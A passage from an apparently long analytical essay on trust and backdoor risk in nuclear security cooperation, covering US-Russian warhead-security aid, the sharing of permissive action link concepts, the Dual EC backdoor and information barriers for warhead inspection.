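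The project went badly for years before that. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon had committed $45 million to the system and that the computers were sitting in warehouses. In 2001 the Russian ministry had also cut the system back to warheads it planned to dismantle, leaving out its operational arsenal. A cautious recipient might do this to limit what a backdoor could reveal, though the report did not give the ministry's reason.

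Before approving the system's extension to sites at missile bases, the Pentagon, for its part, wanted to be sure it wasn't helping Russia manage warheads that were ready for use. The ministry assured it that the bunkers held only warheads in the 12th Main Directorate's custody. With the extension, the system covered essentially all of the directorate's warheads that were not deployed.

The Russians protected the data much better than the locations of their storage sites. In 2003 they were still refusing to tell the Pentagon how many sites they had or where they were. But the Americans had to know where to deliver the small prefabricated buildings that housed the computers, and the Stimson paper names the towns. Although American satellites had probably found many of the sites already, Russia confirmed locations it considered secret by accepting equipment that may have contained no backdoor.

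### Disputes over installation and access

The fences raised a different problem. Congress wanted proof that the Russians were using the equipment as intended, and Digges explains that federal purchasing rules prevented the government from paying for work it couldn't inspect. But the Russian General Staff was unwilling to let American auditors into its warhead stores.

Harahan describes a compromise in which the Russians would keep a camera some distance from the storage site, in a locked box that carried both countries' seals. During an audit, the American team leader would unlock the box and hand the camera to a Russian officer, who would photograph the new fence and return with dated pictures. The officer would have little time to fake them, and the Americans would see only the fence. Officials also discussed having someone pose in front of a fence with that day's newspaper.

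A photograph could show that a fence was standing, but it didn't satisfy the rule on paying for installation. The United States eventually bought 123 km of fencing. By spring 2002 the Russians had put up 42 km, and much of the rest was still in crates. The Pentagon estimated that installation cost about $1 million per kilometre, and the Russian ministry said it didn't have the money.

American engineers had to visit the sites to design more advanced equipment, such as alarms and bunker entry controls. Maslin wanted to keep a "curtain" between the warhead stores and a new training centre at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow. Americans could test equipment and teach Russian guards at the centre, but the stores would stay closed to them. The arrangement worked well for testing, but by 2001 Moon had run out of projects he could justify paying for without seeing where the equipment went.

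The attacks of September 2001 made both governments more flexible, and Russia named eight sites where work could start. In 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements, which stopped new contracts for about eight months. Kenneth Luongo, who led a private group that advised both governments on nuclear security, told Digges that Washington had thrown away a hard-won invitation "to make an ideological point". The two defence ministries signed an access agreement in February 2003.

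The Russian navy was more open. By January 2003 its partner, the US Department of Energy, had improved security at 33 of the navy's 36 warhead sites and visited 24 of them. American officials told GAO that the navy may have been more willing to admit civilian experts than Pentagon officers.

Vice Admiral Yurasov gives a first-hand account of the Russian side of this programme in *The Experience of Cooperation in Accounting, Control, and Physical Protection*. He stresses that only Russian companies with government licences designed and installed the equipment. Each year the two sides agreed on how the Americans would check the work, which included documents and photographs as well as visits. Yurasov insists that the Americans never gained a right of access to defence ministry sites, though they evidently visited many of them as guests.

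### Why Russia accepted the equipment

Russia was short of money. Yurasov writes that in 1996 the defence ministry received enough for 3% of the security equipment the armed forces had requested. After the rouble collapsed in 1998, the ministry even needed help with the railway charges for moving warheads. The Americans paid these charges and hired a company to confirm, without looking inside the wagons, that the trains had run.

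But poverty doesn't explain which offers Russia refused. At $1 million per kilometre, installing the fencing still in storage in 2002 would have cost about $81 million. Russia could have had American money for the work by opening the sites, but it left the fencing in storage. Lack of an alternative may have mattered more than lack of money, at least for the computers. Unlike China when it replaced Windows, Russia in the 1990s had no strong computer industry to turn to.

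Ties between American and Russian weapons scientists may also explain why Russia accepted the equipment. Ding considers such ties decisive for sharing complex technology. By September 1993 the American laboratories had 40 small joint projects with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total. Rady Ilkaev, a leading Russian weapons scientist, recalls in Hecker's roundtable that trust gradually replaced suspicion.

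However, these scientists worked for the atomic energy ministry. The 12th Main Directorate belonged to the defence ministry, and its officers were still wary when they began direct talks with the Americans in 1995. Their trust seems to have come mostly from the programme itself. Maslin noticed that the Americans delivered what they promised, and the project managers on the two sides eventually spoke by phone almost every week. This helps to explain why Russia accepted blankets years before computers and why the missile bases came last, but not why the directorate started cooperating.

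The cooperation may have been easier to start because none of the equipment went inside a weapon. Even TOBOS, an electronic monitor for warhead containers, stayed outside the warhead, and Russian engineers built it. A hidden function in a fence or a database can't stop a missile from launching. Pakistan made a similar distinction when it accepted American fences and training but ruled out foreign technology in its warheads.

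Keeping the equipment outside the weapon did not remove the fear of spying, so the right to inspect mattered. According to the Stimson paper, the Oracle visit and the shielding did much to create trust, and the programme then expanded quickly. "Quickly" overstates the pace, since the project's computers were still in storage in 2003. The effect of the code review is also hard to separate from that of the other precautions. The Russians would probably have refused if they had been required to use American encryption, even after finding nothing in Oracle's code.

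The most plausible explanation is that Russia was willing to consider the computers because they couldn't affect a weapon and it had nothing comparable, and that the checks and its own encryption then made the risk of spying tolerable. A drone monitor wouldn't meet the first condition, because it could affect a weapon.

### After the programme

The CTR agreement with Russia expired in 2013. In November 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea and Western governments had imposed sanctions, Moscow told Washington that it would approve no new nuclear security projects for the following year. In his foreword to the 2017 timeline by Budjeryn and colleagues, William Tobey treats this as the effective end of cooperation inside Russia. He adds that there was a case for changing the arrangement anyway, because Russian nuclear security had improved a great deal and Russia no longer wanted to be an aid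 recipient.

The fences, containers and computers stayed in Russia. American officials can't easily find out how the directorate now uses the inventory system, because it never let them into the Moscow control centre after construction finished.

Some shared knowledge also survives. American specialists developed their own new inventory system, DIAMONDS, while they were advising the Russians, and the two countries' systems work similarly. The Stimson Center author thinks this similarity could help if the countries ever agree to exchange data on all their warheads.

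*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes an electronic version of the warhead passport for such an agreement. It would protect each record with an American and a Russian hash function, formulas that turn a file into a short digital fingerprint. A forger would have to defeat both, so neither country would have to rely on the other's hash function alone.

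## Sharing the idea and letting the rival build the tool

Russia sent experts to California because an American company had written the database. If Russian programmers had written it from an American description, they would have had no foreign code to check. With the drone monitor, the supplier could likewise explain what a good monitor does and let the recipient's own engineers write one.

In self-implementation, the recipient builds its own tool from a shared idea or specification. The supplier may share the idea privately or publish an open specification, which describes what the tool must do so that anyone can build one.

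Either way, no foreign code or part goes into the weapon, so the supplier has nowhere to put a radio receiver or a hidden transmitter. Its engineers don't need to see the weapon either, because the recipient does the fitting. A state can also read a public document without telling anyone, whereas China revealed something about its warheads when it requested American locks. And if everyone reads the same text, the supplier can't give one rival a doctored version.

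### What the Soviet Union learned about American locks

In a 1961 memo, Harold Agnew, the physicist who later brought China's request to Washington, described the permissive action link in a few lines. A small coded receiver sits in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon, and a cable connects it to a plug on the outside. The receiver's switch interrupts the arming circuits until the right signal comes through the plug. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin quotes the memo on a Columbia University web page about the history of the locks. An engineer who knew only Agnew's description could start designing a lock for a weapon that no American had ever seen.

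American officials and scientists let Moscow learn about the idea between 1961 and 1963. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American scientists also discussed them with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs met unofficially. The American strategist Thomas Schelling remarked that the idea was simple. By Ding's reasoning, the two sides could therefore share it without close ties between their scientists.

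The United States shared only the concept of PALs with the Soviet Union, through a speech and some conversations. Some accounts say that it shared PALs, or PAL technology, which makes it sound as if Moscow received hardware. There seems to be no record of an American official offering the Soviet Union an actual lock, so the claim that Soviet leaders refused one for fear of a backdoor is unsupported.

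Bellovin, citing a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, writes that the United States first approached the Soviet Union in 1971 and that the Soviets "weren't interested". He is writing about design details, so the Soviets may have refused those rather than the idea itself. The date conflicts with the earlier sharing, unless Reed was counting only official approaches. Bellovin gives no reason for the refusal. Soviet officials may have feared a trick, been satisfied with their own methods, or been unwilling to discuss warheads with Americans.

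According to Reed, the Soviet Union never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". But Bellovin notes that a former Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, implied that Soviet weapons did have technical controls at some point. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, later described Soviet land-based missiles that could not launch without codes from the General Staff.

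A code that blocks a missile isn't quite a PAL, because a thief could remove the warhead and leave the lock behind. The Soviet Union probably came to use coded locks of some kind, but it is much less clear that the Americans were the reason. The Soviet government had political officers watching its commanders, so it hardly needed to learn from McNaughton that a commander might disobey.

In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use. The agreement left each side to build its own tools and gave neither the right to inspect the other's.

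### Negative guidance

Later locks were harder to defeat and harder to explain, and American law limits what experts may tell foreigners about warheads. From the early 1970s, American experts got around these limits with France through "negative guidance". French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans said only whether they were on the right track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in 1989. American experts used the same method with Russia after the Cold War.

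Short answers can carry a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers to well-chosen questions are enough to pick one design out of more than a million, even though the supplier hands over no drawings and the recipient does all the designing.

But the recipient has to describe its plans to get an answer. France could do this more comfortably with an ally than a state could with its rival. The recipient could reveal less by asking about several designs without saying which one it meant to use. This might have suited Pakistan, which wanted only the general concept of a PAL.

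A dishonest supplier could give false assurance without supplying any tool, by approving a design that it knew how to defeat. The recipient could guard against this by including questions that it had already settled by experiment. If ten of the twenty questions are of this kind and the supplier can't tell which, a single lie has an even chance of being the answer to one of them.

Sometimes the recipient can test the idea independently. In 2000, specialists from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, told Russian colleagues that they used dimethyl sulfoxide, an ordinary industrial solvent, to dissolve explosives that had stuck to other warhead parts during dismantlement. In Hecker's roundtable, Jeff Richardson of Livermore recalls the Russians announcing that the United States "has given us a gift". Russian chemists could buy the solvent at home and test it on a scrap of their own explosive,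 without showing anyone a warhead or relying on what the Americans said about the result.

### The Russian container monitor

An electronic monitor is harder than a cleaning method to copy from a talk. The Russian monitor for warhead containers, called AMIS, came out of longer cooperation between Sandia and VNIIA, a Moscow institute that does similar work on Russian weapons. The TOBOS programme tested AMIS in the field.

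The laboratories began planning in 1998. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the simulated warhead store that VNIIA opened in southern Moscow in December 1999. A crane lifted each container off a truck. Staff checked the contents, attached a monitoring device and entered the container in the inventory before locking it in a vault. Each device then reported regularly to an alarm station on the site and to another about 15 km away.

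Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA says in Hecker's roundtable that Russian weapons institutes and companies designed AMIS. Greg Mann of Sandia says the two laboratories "jointly established" it. Both can be right, since the Russians designed the system and Sandia supported and advised on the work.

Sandia was developing its own monitor, the T-1, at the same time. Each laboratory sent the other a unit to test, and the tests showed that both monitors worked and did much the same job. This let the Russians compare their monitor with an American one without attaching the American one to a warhead container, and it let Sandia examine the Russian monitor without entering a Russian warhead store.

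The Russian defence ministry wanted to see AMIS work under its own routine procedures. It presented the TOBOS programme to American visitors in the autumn of 2000, and officials from both countries met in Albuquerque the following February to plan it, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *International Security News*. A unit on each container would send an alarm to the site's station and to a remote post of the 12th Main Directorate if it detected any unauthorised action.

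The tests took place at a ministry research centre in the north of Saint Petersburg and included versions for storage, trucks and trains. According to Sviridov, the ministry later used some of the technology at its own facilities.

AMIS came much closer to the warheads than the American inventory computers did. Because Russians had designed it, the ministry didn't have to decide whether to trust American code so close to the warheads, and it didn't depend on Washington for updates. The agreement that covered the exchange expired in 2005, after the work had spread into more sensitive subjects and the two governments had begun to argue over legal liability. The advice ended then, but the Russians kept everything they had built.

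### Dual EC

A recipient that builds a tool from a specification still has to trust the specification. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, published Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption programs use as keys. The NSA had supplied the design. Any company could write its own program from the published text, but a program that followed it exactly might let the NSA break the encryption.

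Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator starts with a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

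1. It computes *sP* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It computes *tQ* and outputs almost all of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving off 16 bits.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. This person sees one output, tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point *tQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

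*d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*

The horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number, so the person can predict everything the generator produces from then on. Anyone who doesn't know *d* has no feasible way to find it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They couldn't say whether anybody knew *d*, but the standard didn't explain where the points had come from. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to get American government certification. In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew Dual EC the next year.

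Reading the source code of a Dual EC program or rebuilding it with a clean compiler would not have exposed the backdoor, because the program did exactly what it was supposed to do.

Somebody else also exploited the trap. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its firewalls with a *Q* of its own. In 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised changes in its code. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one in 2012, which would have let whoever knew the matching *d* read customers' encrypted traffic. Because the design already had room for a backdoor, the intruder only had to change a number.

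A specification for the drone monitor could contain a similar trap. It might require the monitor to block a shot whenever the picture's contrast falls below a certain value, and the supplier's ships might carry smoke generators that lower the contrast past that point. The recipient's engineers would unknowingly build the trap themselves by following the specification. They should ask for the reasoning behind every number in it, and replace the numbers with their own where they can.

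### Open competitions and national standards

NIST had chosen an earlier standard, the AES cipher, much more openly. It invited proposals in 1997 and received 15 acceptable designs from around the world. The designers had to explain their choices, and cryptographers spent the next two years publicly trying to break one another's ciphers. In 2000 NIST picked a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA approved it for top-secret information in 2003, so the United States now protects some of its most important secrets with a foreign design.

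Simon and Speck met much more resistance. The NSA published these two ciphers for small devices in 2013 and asked ISO, the international standards body, to adopt them. The specifications were complete and short, and academic cryptographers didn't break the full versions. But experts from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected because they remembered Dual EC and thought the NSA had explained too little about its design choices. In 2018, ISO gave up on standardising the ciphers for general use.

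The ciphers may well have been sound. If so, the NSA's earlier promotion of a dishonest standard, Dual EC, led even allies to reject an honest one. This is some evidence that discovery of a backdoor makes later offers less credible, though the rejection came too late to deter the NSA from promoting Dual EC.

An open competition may not satisfy a rival. NIST ran another one to find encryption that future quantum computers could not break, and published the first resulting standards in August 2024. European researchers had done much of the design work. A Chinese standards institute still invited proposals from around the world for a separate set of algorithms in February 2025.

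China already had its own ciphers, such as SM4, and its motives may again mix security with industrial policy. Its cryptographers can still use all the published research. By running the selection itself, China does not have to trust an American agency's choice of algorithm or of the numbers inside it. But fewer foreign experts may try to break the resulting standards, unless the Chinese competition interests them as much as the American one did.

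### What the builder has to work out alone

The simple idea behind the PAL left out most of what makes a lock hard to defeat. American engineers still had much to learn after 1961, according to Columbia University's history. They buried the locks deep in the weapon and added a protective skin that disables the weapon if anyone cuts through it. A thief who needed ten seconds per try could enter all 10,000 possible four-digit codes in about 28 hours, so later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

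Even entering a code was hard to get right. American weapons need a separate signal to show that a person intends to arm them, and engineers at Sandia studied how an operator should enter it. They found that typing 24 ones and zeros was too unreliable and that typing a shorter code in another form was unsafe, so they suggested that the operator insert a physical object, such as a memory chip, into a reader. Sandia's work on this signal is mostly unclassified, so a rival can read it. But a Soviet engineer in 1962 who had heard only that a weapon should need a code would have had to discover such problems himself.

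Ding argues that contact between engineers can fill some of the gaps that documents leave. But engineers may need equipment as well as knowledge. In the 1990s, Russian weapons scientists believed that Washington had promised them fast computers to help keep their warheads safe without nuclear tests. American officials blocked the transfer, and the dispute damaged relations for years.

A recipient that builds its own tool will probably make more mistakes than an experienced supplier, and even the most experienced builders make serious ones. The American W47 warhead had a safety wire in its core that absorbed neutrons, and a mechanism pulled it out to arm the weapon. After long storage, the wire tended to break when the mechanism pulled it. For a time, much of the American submarine fleet carried defective warheads because of a device meant to prevent accidents. The defect had much the same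 effect as a rival's kill switch, although the rival didn't control it and probably didn't know about it.

That difference matters to a recipient choosing between its own clumsy monitor and a polished foreign one. Its own monitor may fail more often, but its rival has to find the flaws before it can use them. But if the drones are likely to cause an accident next year, the recipient may not have time to learn from its mistakes. Even the United States, which invented the PAL, did not finish fitting the locks to its weapons in Europe and elsewhere until about 1976.

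A supplier that publishes a specification also gives up the ability to restrict it to responsible governments. Bellovin suggests that American officials keep the details of PALs secret mainly from states and groups that have no nuclear weapons and might steal one.

The supplier also can't confirm that the rival has built the tool properly, or at all. More than sixty years after McNaughton's speech, Americans who have studied the subject still disagree about whether the Soviet Union had PALs. Even if a lock is installed, it may be useless, and the supplier has little hope of finding out. Bellovin writes that the unlock code at American missile silos was once set to eight zeros, though the US Air Force has denied this.

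Exchanging sample units, as Sandia and VNIIA did, lets the supplier check the recipient's design. It doesn't show how many containers in Russia carry the monitor or whether anyone responds to its alarms. The Americans would have had to enter the warhead stores to find that out, and the Russians had designed their own monitor partly so that nobody would need to enter them.

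## Joint design and audit in nuclear warhead inspection

When a state builds its own safety tool, its rival can't tell whether the tool works. In a joint audit, two states examine the same device under agreed rules, and they may also design it together. Weapons laboratories have worked on such devices since the late 1980s, because a treaty on dismantling nuclear warheads would need a device that both sides trust.

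Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, and inspectors could check those limits by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A warhead in storage is hidden in a sealed container, so inspectors have to rely on its owner to tell them what is inside.

### What each side has to believe

Suppose the host, the country that owns the warheads, declares that a container holds one and offers to dismantle it. If the container holds scrap metal instead, the host can destroy the scrap and keep a real warhead somewhere else. The inspector therefore wants to measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming through the container wall. But a good measurement would reveal how much plutonium the warhead contains and how it is arranged. So a machine has to take the measurement, and the inspector has to believe its answer without seeing the data. The host fears that the machine could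 be used to spy on the warhead's design, and the inspector fears that it could confirm a fake warhead as real.

Under the earlier INF and START treaties, inspectors supplied their own radiation equipment. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, argue that the host must supply the equipment for inspecting warheads, because protecting the warhead's design takes priority. This gives the host an opportunity to cheat. The physicist Alexander Glaser explains in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

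Engineers split the problem into two checks. In certification, the host confirms that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets. In authentication, the inspector confirms that it reports truthfully. Either check is fairly easy alone, but they interfere with each other, because whoever handles the equipment last could have altered it. If the inspector's engineers approve the machine on Monday and the host examines it privately on Tuesday, the host could replace a chip. If they reverse the order, the inspector could add a transmitter. After the measurement, the host won't let the inspector open the machine at all, since secret data may remain inside. (Russia had an easier task with Oracle's database, because the Americans didn't need to believe anything it reported.)

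According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), two things protect the inspector's interests. Either side can veto the design, and the host is discouraged from taking advantage of its position because it will be the inspector on the next visit. But the paper assumes that both states want the agreement to succeed, and leaves aside the case where one doesn't. That is a large assumption, since a state that planned to plant a backdoor would probably pretend to want the agreement too.

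### From the detector to the light

An information barrier surrounds the secret measurement and lets out only an agreed result. To check the amount of plutonium in a container, it might work like this:

1. A detector records the radiation from the closed container.
2. A computer inside a shielded enclosure calculates that the container holds 3.5 kg of plutonium.
3. The computer compares this figure with a threshold that both sides agreed beforehand, say 2 kg.
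4. A green light comes on outside the enclosure, because 3.5 is more than 2. The figure itself stays inside.

The inspector learns one bit, as a supplier would from a test suite that reports only pass or fail. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* recommends building the information barrier from several simple layers, so that no single failure can release a secret. It adds that the best way to protect data is never to collect it.

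A property such as "more than 2 kg of plutonium" is called an attribute. Attributes are easy to agree on, but a host could satisfy this one with any large enough lump of plutonium. The alternative is for the machine to compare each new container with a template, which is a stored measurement of a real warhead. This check is harder to cheat, but the template is secret, and the inspector must be sure it came from a real warhead.

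### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to turn this idea into a working inspection system between 1996 and 2002. Under their Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA would have monitored plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, even while the shape of the material was still secret. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for a measurement too limited to reveal anything secret. They found none, so they chose to measure attributes behind information barriers.

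They also decided not to try to prove that an object was a warhead or part of one, because that would have required templates. The inspectors would have learned only that a container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

American laboratories built a system that used five computers to measure six attributes, and demonstrated its barrier for a Russian delegation. The visitors chose a sample for the operators to remeasure, and saw the system shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, they could approach the equipment only after the operators had switched it off and secured it. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) know of one occasion, probably this one, when the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified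 object with Russian visitors present, though the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

By November 2001 Russia and the United States had almost settled the terms of a model agreement and had largely worked out how inspections would start at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, blames the Bush and Putin administrations for letting it end unused. In their final report, the participants found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the work. This looks optimistic, because Russia did not finish the device it was building for the purpose until seven years later.

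### The Russian-built AVNG

VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, developed the device under a contract with American laboratories. It was called AVNG, for "Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays". Its three lights showed whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.

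AVNG had an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Grooves in the side of a container marked its contents as unclassified and let the operators use the open mode.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day test in June 2009. The Russians had made four plutonium samples weighing between 1 and 3.5 kg, with certified compositions, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, where they followed the tests by telephone in the morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon. To show that the video was genuine, the Russians held up objects that the Americans had given them that day, such as an airline baggage tag. The Americans could also ask the operators to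 wave at the camera, and on one occasion they chose the next sample.

AVNG displayed the correct lights every time. On the last day, the operators filled in the groove on one container to make the machine treat a known sample as secret. They also opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. The machine shut down as intended.

These results show that AVNG could measure plutonium, but they are weaker evidence that a Russian government determined to cheat couldn't have made it give false results. A baggage tag proves when somebody made a video, but it doesn't show what is inside the machine. A dishonest builder could even have exploited the groove by programming the machine to give correct results whenever it detected one. The test with the filled groove partly addresses this, but the builder knew it was a test.

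Keith Tolk of Sandia calls such a feature a "hidden switch". In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007), he warns that performance testing will not find one, because the equipment works correctly until its owner activates the switch. An open mode is more convincing if the inspector can confirm that the computers collecting the data work exactly the same way in both modes.

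The engineers cooperated well by most accounts. Luke (2010) reports in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that they met twice a year at first and held monthly telephone conferences. The Russian barrier closely resembled the American ones, which Luke attributes to the two countries having the same secrets to protect. But the project took far too long, and staff turnover caused further delays. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a machine together if they work hard enough. MacArthur and his co-authors are more cautious, and write that the project explored some of the issues in joint development but was not a true case of it.

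### The American template system

The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) was an American attempt to make a template trustworthy. Sandia developed it between 1999 and 2001 from equipment that Pantex, the US warhead assembly plant, had used since 1994 to confirm the contents of its own containers. Pantex didn't need to hide the results from its own staff, so most of the new work went into the information barrier.

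TRIS has two computers in a welded steel canister, with a thick steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one communicates with the operator's keypad and screen. They exchange signals by light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data is inside, only whole numbers can pass, each standing for a fixed message such as a successful match.

The inspector can check three parts of the system without opening it:

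- **The canister.** The metal in a weld forms a random crystal pattern. A scanner records this pattern in about ten minutes, and would also find a hole that someone had drilled and filled.
- **The program.** The inspector types in a number, and the machine uses it to calculate a fingerprint of all its software. The result must match that of an identical machine with trusted software.
- **The template.** The machine signs the template with a secret key, which it makes from random numbers supplied by both sides. Neither side can work out the key from its own number alone.

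The software check works only if the hardware has not been tampered with. A corrupted computer could calculate the fingerprint from a clean copy of the program and run a different program during the inspection. TRIS also had other weaknesses. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the unit that sorted the detector's signals sat outside the protected canister, and the software check did not cover the data in one programmable chip.

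Sandia completed an improved version in 2011 and has since designed a third. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* that they turned the circuit boards to make them easier to X-ray, and put the red and black computers in separate enclosures.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, Britain could not show Norwegian engineers any warhead data. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapon material. The next used a simple 8-bit processor to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams.

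They tested this barrier on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in the autumn of 2012. They then improved its accuracy and tested the new analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards in 2014. They also wrote the software twice to learn which version was easier to authenticate. One version was in a language that needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly code, which a much simpler program translates into processor instructions. Assembly code is harder to read but less vulnerable to Thompson's compiler trick.

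*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, calls the barrier a research tool and expects difficulties in using it for real inspections. An exercise in December 2010 showed some of these difficulties. Norwegians played inspectors visiting a British site that stood in for a foreign warhead store. For security reasons, their hosts gave them no plans of the building and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors misunderstood what the building was for and couldn't judge how the host might trick a detector used there. Even if the detector had not been tampered with, they would have been unsure what they were measuring.

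### Choosing machines at random

Random selection lets inspectors take machines apart without touching the one that measures the warhead. After the two sides agree on a design, the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes others home, where engineers can examine them for as long as they like. The host is the last to have private access to the machine used for the measurement, but it doesn't know in advance which one the inspector will pick.

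Suppose there are *n* copies, the host has altered *m* of them, and the inspector takes *k* apart. The inspector can choose *k* copies in C(*n*, *k*) ways, and C(*n* − *m*, *k*) of these choices contain no altered copy. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

provided that the inspector recognises every altered copy. With ten copies, there are 252 ways to choose five. If the host has altered one copy, 126 of these choices miss it, so the inspector has a 50% chance of finding it. If the host has altered three, only 21 choices miss them all, and the chance rises to about 92%.

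The host gains nothing unless an altered copy also measures the warhead, so a 50% chance is better than it may seem. The odds below assume that the inspector picks the working machine at random from the five that remain.

| Altered copies out of ten | Inspector finds one | Altered copy is used and nobody finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

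The host's best strategy is to alter a single copy, but even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. To hide many warheads, it also has to pass more than one inspection. If it altered one copy in each new batch of ten, it would have only a 3% chance of getting through five inspections without being caught.

The inspector also has to make sure that nobody swaps or alters the machines after the choice. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, say this is especially hard when a large machine stays in the host's building, far from the border. They suggest building the machine from modules small enough for inspectors to carry home, but not so small that the inspectors lose track of them. Making extra copies to take apart also costs money.

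### A flaw in every copy

Random selection can't expose a flaw in the shared design that the inspectors don't recognise. All ten copies would contain the flaw and match the agreed drawings, so taking apart five instead of one wouldn't help.

MacArthur and his co-authors would forbid "black boxes", meaning any part of the design that one side doesn't fully understand. The rule is sensible, but inspectors may wrongly believe they understand a part. A host could set a trap like the one in the Dual EC standard by proposing an energy threshold for the detector that looks reasonable but allows a particular mixture of materials to pass as plutonium.

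The manufacturer could also alter every chip while leaving the drawings unchanged. In INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an American workshop, Sébastien Philippe and four colleagues discuss chips that misbehave only at a certain temperature or after ageing. Inspectors testing the chips at home might never reproduce those conditions.

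Tolk recommends buying parts and compilers anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to tamper with. This protects against a chip altered for one customer, but not against a flaw in every chip the factory sells. Inspectors would also like to test the chosen machine on a sample the host can't identify. MacArthur and his co-authors find it hard to see how they could, because a realistic sample contains several kilograms of the host's plutonium, which stays in the host's building.

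### Host hardware with the inspector's program

In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), Sandia engineers Brotz, Polack and colleagues propose that the host supply the red hardware that processes the secret data and the inspector supply the program that runs on it. Each side would also bring its own black unit to receive the result.

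The host can make sure its hardware has no radio and cannot send out anything but the agreed result. The inspector knows what the program should do and doesn't have to rely on the host's display for the answer. Neither side has to accept a complete machine from the other.

But each side could cheat through the part it supplies. The host could build hardware that runs the inspector's program incorrectly when a real inspection begins. The inspector could write a program that leaks secrets through the permitted output, for instance by waiting slightly longer before reporting a heavier warhead. The host would therefore want to read the program and set a fixed reporting time, and the inspector would still want to take some of the hardware apart.

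The hardware would use a reprogrammable chip with fewer unneeded functions than an ordinary processor. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, hope engineers could examine it once and then use it with many kinds of detector. This would save a lot of work, but an undetected flaw would affect every kind of inspection that used the hardware.

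### Very simple or old electronics

Another approach is to use a processor simple enough for both sides to understand completely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and built a working replica from separate transistors, so an inspector can compare a chip with the photographs and the replica.

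The 6502 processor's age also reduces the risk of a backdoor, because the engineers who designed it in the 1970s could hardly have planted one for a warhead inspection machine that nobody had thought of yet. Its limited computing power leaves little room for a hidden program.

The Apple sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts *M* with the template's counts *T* by calculating

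χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

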